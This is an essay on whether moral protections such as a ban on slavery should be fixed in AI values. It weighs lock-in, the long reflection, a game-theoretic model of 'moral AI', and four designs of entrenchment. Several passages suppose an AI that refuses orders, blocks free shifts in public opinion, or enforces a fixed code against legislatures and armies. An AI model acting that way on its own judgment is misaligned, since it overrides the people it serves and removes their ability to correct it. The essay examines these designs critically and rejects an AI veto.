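The ban on slavery is the best candidate for entrenchment. In the two-state model, a society needs about 75 per cent confidence in a commitment before entrenching it, and people today can be far more confident than that about slavery being wrong. Each commitment has to pass the test separately, because a long list of well-supported commitments probably contains a mistake. So this premise supports entrenching a short list of commitments at most.

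The usual objection to fixing values is that earlier societies were sure of theirs too. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* uses the hypothetical example of the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. That would have been a disaster, but the example is a better argument against fixing a whole morality than against fixing one prohibition. The Romans were also proud of having abolished human sacrifice, and nobody today would regret it if they had made that ban permanent.

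It is harder to know how a sound principle applies to new cases. An AI that enforced a ban on slavery might have to decide whether the ban covers AI systems that people own and put to work. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives the rights of AI systems as an example of a question that people are not yet wise enough to settle. An AI with a fixed rule would settle it anyway, however its training happened to imply.

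### Whether human revision is the main danger

Even a small risk of loss adds up over long periods. If a society has a 1 in 500 chance each year of dropping a protection, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of keeping it without interruption for 1,000 years. The society may restore the protection, as France did in 1848, but people go without it until then.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long period of moral debate might be dangerous, because if today's moral views are partly the result of luck, a thousand more years of change could undo them. MacAskill answered that moral change is not a random walk, because good arguments influence what people believe, though he thinks the influence is weak.

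Much of the danger remains despite his answer. If argument had no influence, and corrections and losses were equally likely, a commitment that is almost certainly right today would eventually have only an even chance of being right. A weak influence would raise that chance somewhat, but probably not to the confidence people now have that slavery is wrong.

The better objection is that people in power can be the ones who reverse moral progress. Bonaparte's government restored slavery, a state convention took the vote from Black Louisianans, and Hungary's governing party restricted Pride. People in similar positions would probably have the most control over powerful AI, so fixing its values would protect a minority from them only if somebody with better values did the fixing first.

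### What it costs to let AI hold a value

Bad reasoning can corrupt even a value that an AI holds faithfully, as in Wei Dai's example of the civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure. In the same exchange with Finnveden and colleagues, Dai considered whether the civilisation could prevent this by locking in something more concrete, such as a particular design for producing pleasure. But the design might be poor from the start, and a flawed argument could still mislead the AI about how best to pursue it.

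Fixing a value in an AI might not prevent regression if the AI could be persuaded to reinterpret it. An AI with a fixed commitment against slavery that accepted Carlyle's case for making freed West Indians work as "servants" would impose forced labour without noticing any change in its values. A precise list of forbidden acts would be harder to argue around, but it would also preserve any mistakes its drafters had made. Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI without such flaws, but does not know how to show that this is feasible.

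Fixing values in AI could also harm people's own moral thinking. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that developers will tend to encode the prevailing morality because customers prefer machines that share their values. People would then hand moral decisions over to the machines, as some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them, and reformers would find them harder to persuade. Since reform usually begins with a minority persuading a majority, the prevailing norms would become harder to change. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, which still contains rules from the time of masters and servants.

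Fixing values in AI is meant to harden norms such as a ban on slavery. But Kenward and Sinclair reply that an AI cannot work with only a few agreed principles. Human rights do not determine whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, or how a hospital should ration treatment. The AI needs views on such questions too, and those views could harden along with the ban.

Developers could instead give machines more progressive values than their users have. Kenward and Sinclair object that this would replace public debate with the engineers' outlook. They also predict that it would fail, because people tend to resent those who seem to claim the moral high ground, and they discount the opinions of outsiders, including machines.

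That prediction now looks too confident. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot argued for stricter standards with 26 participants who had judged some acts fairly mildly. Their average rating of how immoral the acts were rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. But the participants seem not to have noticed that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, so they had little reason to resent it. People may still reject a machine that moralises openly. If they accept only hidden persuasion, the objection about bypassing public debate becomes more serious.

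Writing values down precisely can make them harder to improve. In *1. Premise one* and the essays that follow it, Nora Ammann (2023) examines how AI could affect the way people's values change. In one of the later essays, Ammann borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that explicit measures narrow people's attention to whatever they measure. A recruiter reading job applications may discover a quality the firm had not thought to look for. An AI that scores applications against fixed criteria will miss that quality more consistently than a person would. A society that let AI apply a fixed moral code could similarly stop noticing the cases that show what the code leaves out.

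### A model in which moral AI loses its users

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model another possible drawback, in which AI makes people behave better but makes good people rarer. Their "moral AI" acts for its user and can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect.

The model uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, two people who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people always defect if they can. *Conditional cooperators* value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, and they cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

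Suppose that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators:

1. Without AI, they expect to meet a cooperator at most 40 per cent of the time, so they defect. Everyone gets 1.
2. When moral AI becomes available, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose it. Others can see that choice, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating.
3. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit the users of moral AI. They now get about 2.1 on average, and conditional cooperators get about 1.3.
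4. The model assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one-sixth, at which point nobody wants moral AI and everyone defects again.

Both groups gain at first. Without moral AI, everyone would have earned the same, so conditional cooperators would have remained 40 per cent of the population. But in the long run, moral AI leaves the society with as little cooperation as before and fewer people disposed to cooperate.

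This result depends on some strong assumptions. Ao and Wu assume that people must interact with randomly assigned partners, that everyone can choose any AI at no cost, and that profitable preferences spread. The last assumption is doubtful for moral views, which also spread through argument, sometimes among people who lose money by holding them. The result still holds with small imperfections. If people sometimes fail to see which AI they are facing, the decline stops sooner. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, the decline goes further, because the AI stays attractive for longer.

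The important exception is when people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI. In one possible equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets 3, and selfish people have no advantage. But in some other equilibria, selfish people still do better.

The model is therefore a warning about restraint that only some people adopt. Making moral AI compulsory for everyone would also remove the advantage selfish people have, but someone would need enough power to suppress every unconstrained AI.

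### Who may fix values for everyone

Fixing a protection in AI would bind people who never agreed to it. This is a weak objection to a ban on slavery, since a slaveholder's refusal to consent has no weight against the people he enslaves. A democratic decision would give the protection some added authority. Kenward and Sinclair think even an honest attempt to encode prevailing norms has a kind of democratic legitimacy that a group of engineers choosing better norms would lack.

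Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, is much more suspicious, and complains that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as "humanity's (partial) legislator" without authority from living or future people. MacAskill hoped to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if some lock-in is coming anyway, he prefers the values to be open-minded and exploratory. Schliesser replies that taking moral disagreement seriously also means tolerating people who are closed-minded or who dislike moral risk. Drawing on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, he argues that it is very bad to implicate people in ends they find repugnant, and that they will resist.

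If that complaint is fair against someone who wants to keep the future open, it is much stronger against someone who wants to close it. I think it defeats any proposal to fix a complete moral code. It has less force against a short list of prohibitions on what people may do to each other, because those mostly restrain people from imposing their own ends on others.

Companies currently decide what their AI will refuse to do. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI has rules that neither developers nor users can override, and that Anthropic combines "hard constraints" with behaviour its customers can adjust. The companies can rewrite these rules, so nothing is permanently fixed. Forethought points out that if one project built AI far more capable than people, the most obvious arrangement would give its governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's constitution, though no public has given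 a company's board that authority.

### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

MacAskill's answer to uncertainty about values is to postpone the decision. In a *long reflection*, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Supporters have suggested that this might last from centuries to a million years. Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

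MacAskill doesn't expect a long reflection to happen by itself. He argues that without intervention, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win. He therefore thinks people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the *lock-in paradox*. His candidates include certain forms of free speech and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

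In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a power strong enough to protect the reflection and limit competition between countries could itself freeze the world's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also suspects that many people like the idea because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. Elsewhere he adds that people might come to see a static world as the proper one. He also says the reflection might never end if a small group could veto ending it.

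This is a serious problem for a reflection lasting centuries, and MacAskill does not answer it in the passages Hanson quotes. It is less serious for smaller protections, because the danger Hanson describes grows with the power a protection requires. Many countries already protect free speech without a world government.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) offers a more modest version. "Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on course for one of the best possible futures. The leading country might pause the most advanced AI development for a month and use the time to decide whether to extend the pause. Or a world convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year. Each decision would be small and made with the latest information. But as Jacob Watts commented beneath the post, conventions that set rules for longer and longer periods also look like a gradual slide into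 lock-in.

Extra time may not be enough either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists reasons for doubt, including that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and often treat morality as a competition for status.

There are milder ways to protect moral gains than fixing AI's values. Forethought suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and building communication tools that are hard to censor. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and sustain a diversity of values.

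These measures make it hard to defend the premise that nothing milder would work, though nobody has tested them against very powerful AI. One of them, building AI that refuses to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, is itself a small case of fixing values, because users cannot revise that value. So the practical choice is partly about how much to fix and who can change it later.

### Four designs and three cases

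There are at least four ways to design such protection:

- *Fixed content.* The AI permanently enforces a particular moral code.
- *Fixed procedure.* The AI enforces only the rules for changing the law, and accepts whatever they produce.
- *Fixed term.* The AI enforces a code for, say, 20 years, after which the code lapses unless people renew it.
- *Amendable limits.* The AI refuses to take part in a short list of acts, such as enslaving people or helping with a coup. Humans can change the list, but only slowly and with broad agreement.

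The table applies them to three cases. In one, Americans build an AI on the majority morality of 1860. In another, a new regime orders AI to drop protections for a minority. In the last, moral opinion shifts slowly as people argue freely over decades.

| Design | Morality of 1860 | Order from a new regime | Slow, free shift of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed content | Slavery continues for good | The AI refuses | The AI blocks it |
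| Fixed procedure | Slave states can veto abolition | The AI refuses after a coup, but obeys a lawful majority | The AI accepts it |
| Fixed term | Slavery has protection until 1880, then needs renewal | The AI refuses until the term ends | People wait up to 20 years |
| Amendable limits | Depends on the list and on who can amend it | The AI refuses unless the regime can amend the list | The AI accepts it at once, unless it concerns the list |

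No opinion polls exist from 1860, but in 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. An AI with that morality as fixed content would have enforced slavery against revolts and armies as well as legislatures. This design does best against a hostile regime, but here it produces the worst result in the table.

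Fixing only the procedure for revising values can also entrench injustice. The procedure of 1860 gave no vote to women or to enslaved people, and let the slave states block an amendment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that rules for settling conflicts between values are themselves values, about which people also disagree. The design would work much better with a procedure that gave everyone a vote, but the majority of 1860 would not have chosen one. Even a good procedure is not enough to protect a small minority. Hungary's parliament restricted Pride by lawful votes, and an AI that checked only the procedure would have let the police enforce the restrictions.

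A fixed term limits how long any mistake can last. If the need for a change arises at a random point in a 20-year term, people will wait 10 years on average. *The Specification Trap* objects that a system updated on a schedule still pursues a fixed target between updates. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than never updating. A fixed term can also make agreement easier, because those who dislike the rules know that they will get another chance to change them. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

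Forethought also suggests measuring a term by how much computing is done rather than in years, which would help if AI made society change very fast. But a regime in power when the term ends can let the protections lapse or write the next code itself. MacAskill likewise worries about rulers who use one secure period to establish a longer one.

Amendable limits seem to me the best of the four, because they leave most moral questions open and still make a hostile regime's work harder. How long they last depends on the amendment rule. If the regime can change that rule first, or controls the courts that interpret it, the limits will not hold for long. Requiring the consent of the people who stand to lose a protection could help, but the slaveholders of 1860 would have claimed the same veto to defend their property rights in slaves. The drafters have to decide whom to protect, so the limits must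 name prohibited acts, such as enslaving someone, rather than just protect "existing rights".

MacAskill also warns that a minimal set of norms could lead gradually to a much more complete lock-in. An AI that enforces a few norms needs some power to watch for violations, and whoever controls that power may want to add more norms. Having the AI only refuse to help with violations would reduce this danger, but it would also provide less protection, because a regime could turn to people or other machines.

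### Whether AI could tell persuasion from manipulation

The same law can result from a new regime's order or from people freely changing their minds. An AI that could reliably tell which had happened could block the order and accept the change of mind. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes the general aim for AI as neither causing illegitimate changes in people's values nor preventing legitimate ones.

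Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, whatever values it produced. In her examples, a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz goes to concerts for weeks and comes to love it. A woman comes to love it after joining a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Their new values are the same, but the man directed the process and could have stopped it at any time. A third person comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps supplying videos about it. Ammann considers that case ambiguous, because nobody forced the viewer, but the algorithm served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. She offers the test as a starting point, not a complete account.

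Some political cases would be easy to judge by this test. The French legislature restored slavery in three days without hearing from the people concerned. Louisiana's 1898 convention disenfranchised the voters who would have objected. An AI could check whether critics could speak, those affected could vote, and people could still reverse the change.

The recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations among American Republicans is more like the case of the third jazz lover. People were free to disagree with their leaders, but many may have followed them without much thought. Most people's moral views, including the correct ones, probably formed in a similar way.

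Asking people whether they changed their minds freely would not establish whether the change was legitimate, because they may not notice persuasion, as the experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests. An AI with access to chatbots' instructions might detect a persuasion campaign when its targets could not. But AI systems would be among the main influences on opinion, so the AI might have helped cause the change it was judging. A flawed argument could also mislead the AI about legitimacy, as Dai fears could happen with any fixed value.

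Even an AI that was fairly good at detecting manipulated moral shifts would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of manipulated shifts, wrongly flags 10 per cent of free ones, and one shift in ten is manipulated. Then half the shifts it flags will be free. With that error rate, an AI could reasonably call for a delay and a public inquiry, but it should not have a veto.

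Legitimacy is also different from moral improvement. People can argue freely and still end up with a worse view. Ammann accepts that an improvement can be illegitimate too, and would rule out pressing a magic button that made everyone peaceful, at least if people could not opt out.

France's first abolition of slavery would be a hard case for an AI that accepted moral change only when it came through calm and voluntary persuasion, because that abolition took an armed revolt. The AI would have flagged the change as illegitimate unless it recognised that slavery was itself coercion and had kept enslaved people out of the argument until then. An AI built on the majority morality of 1860 would probably not have recognised that.
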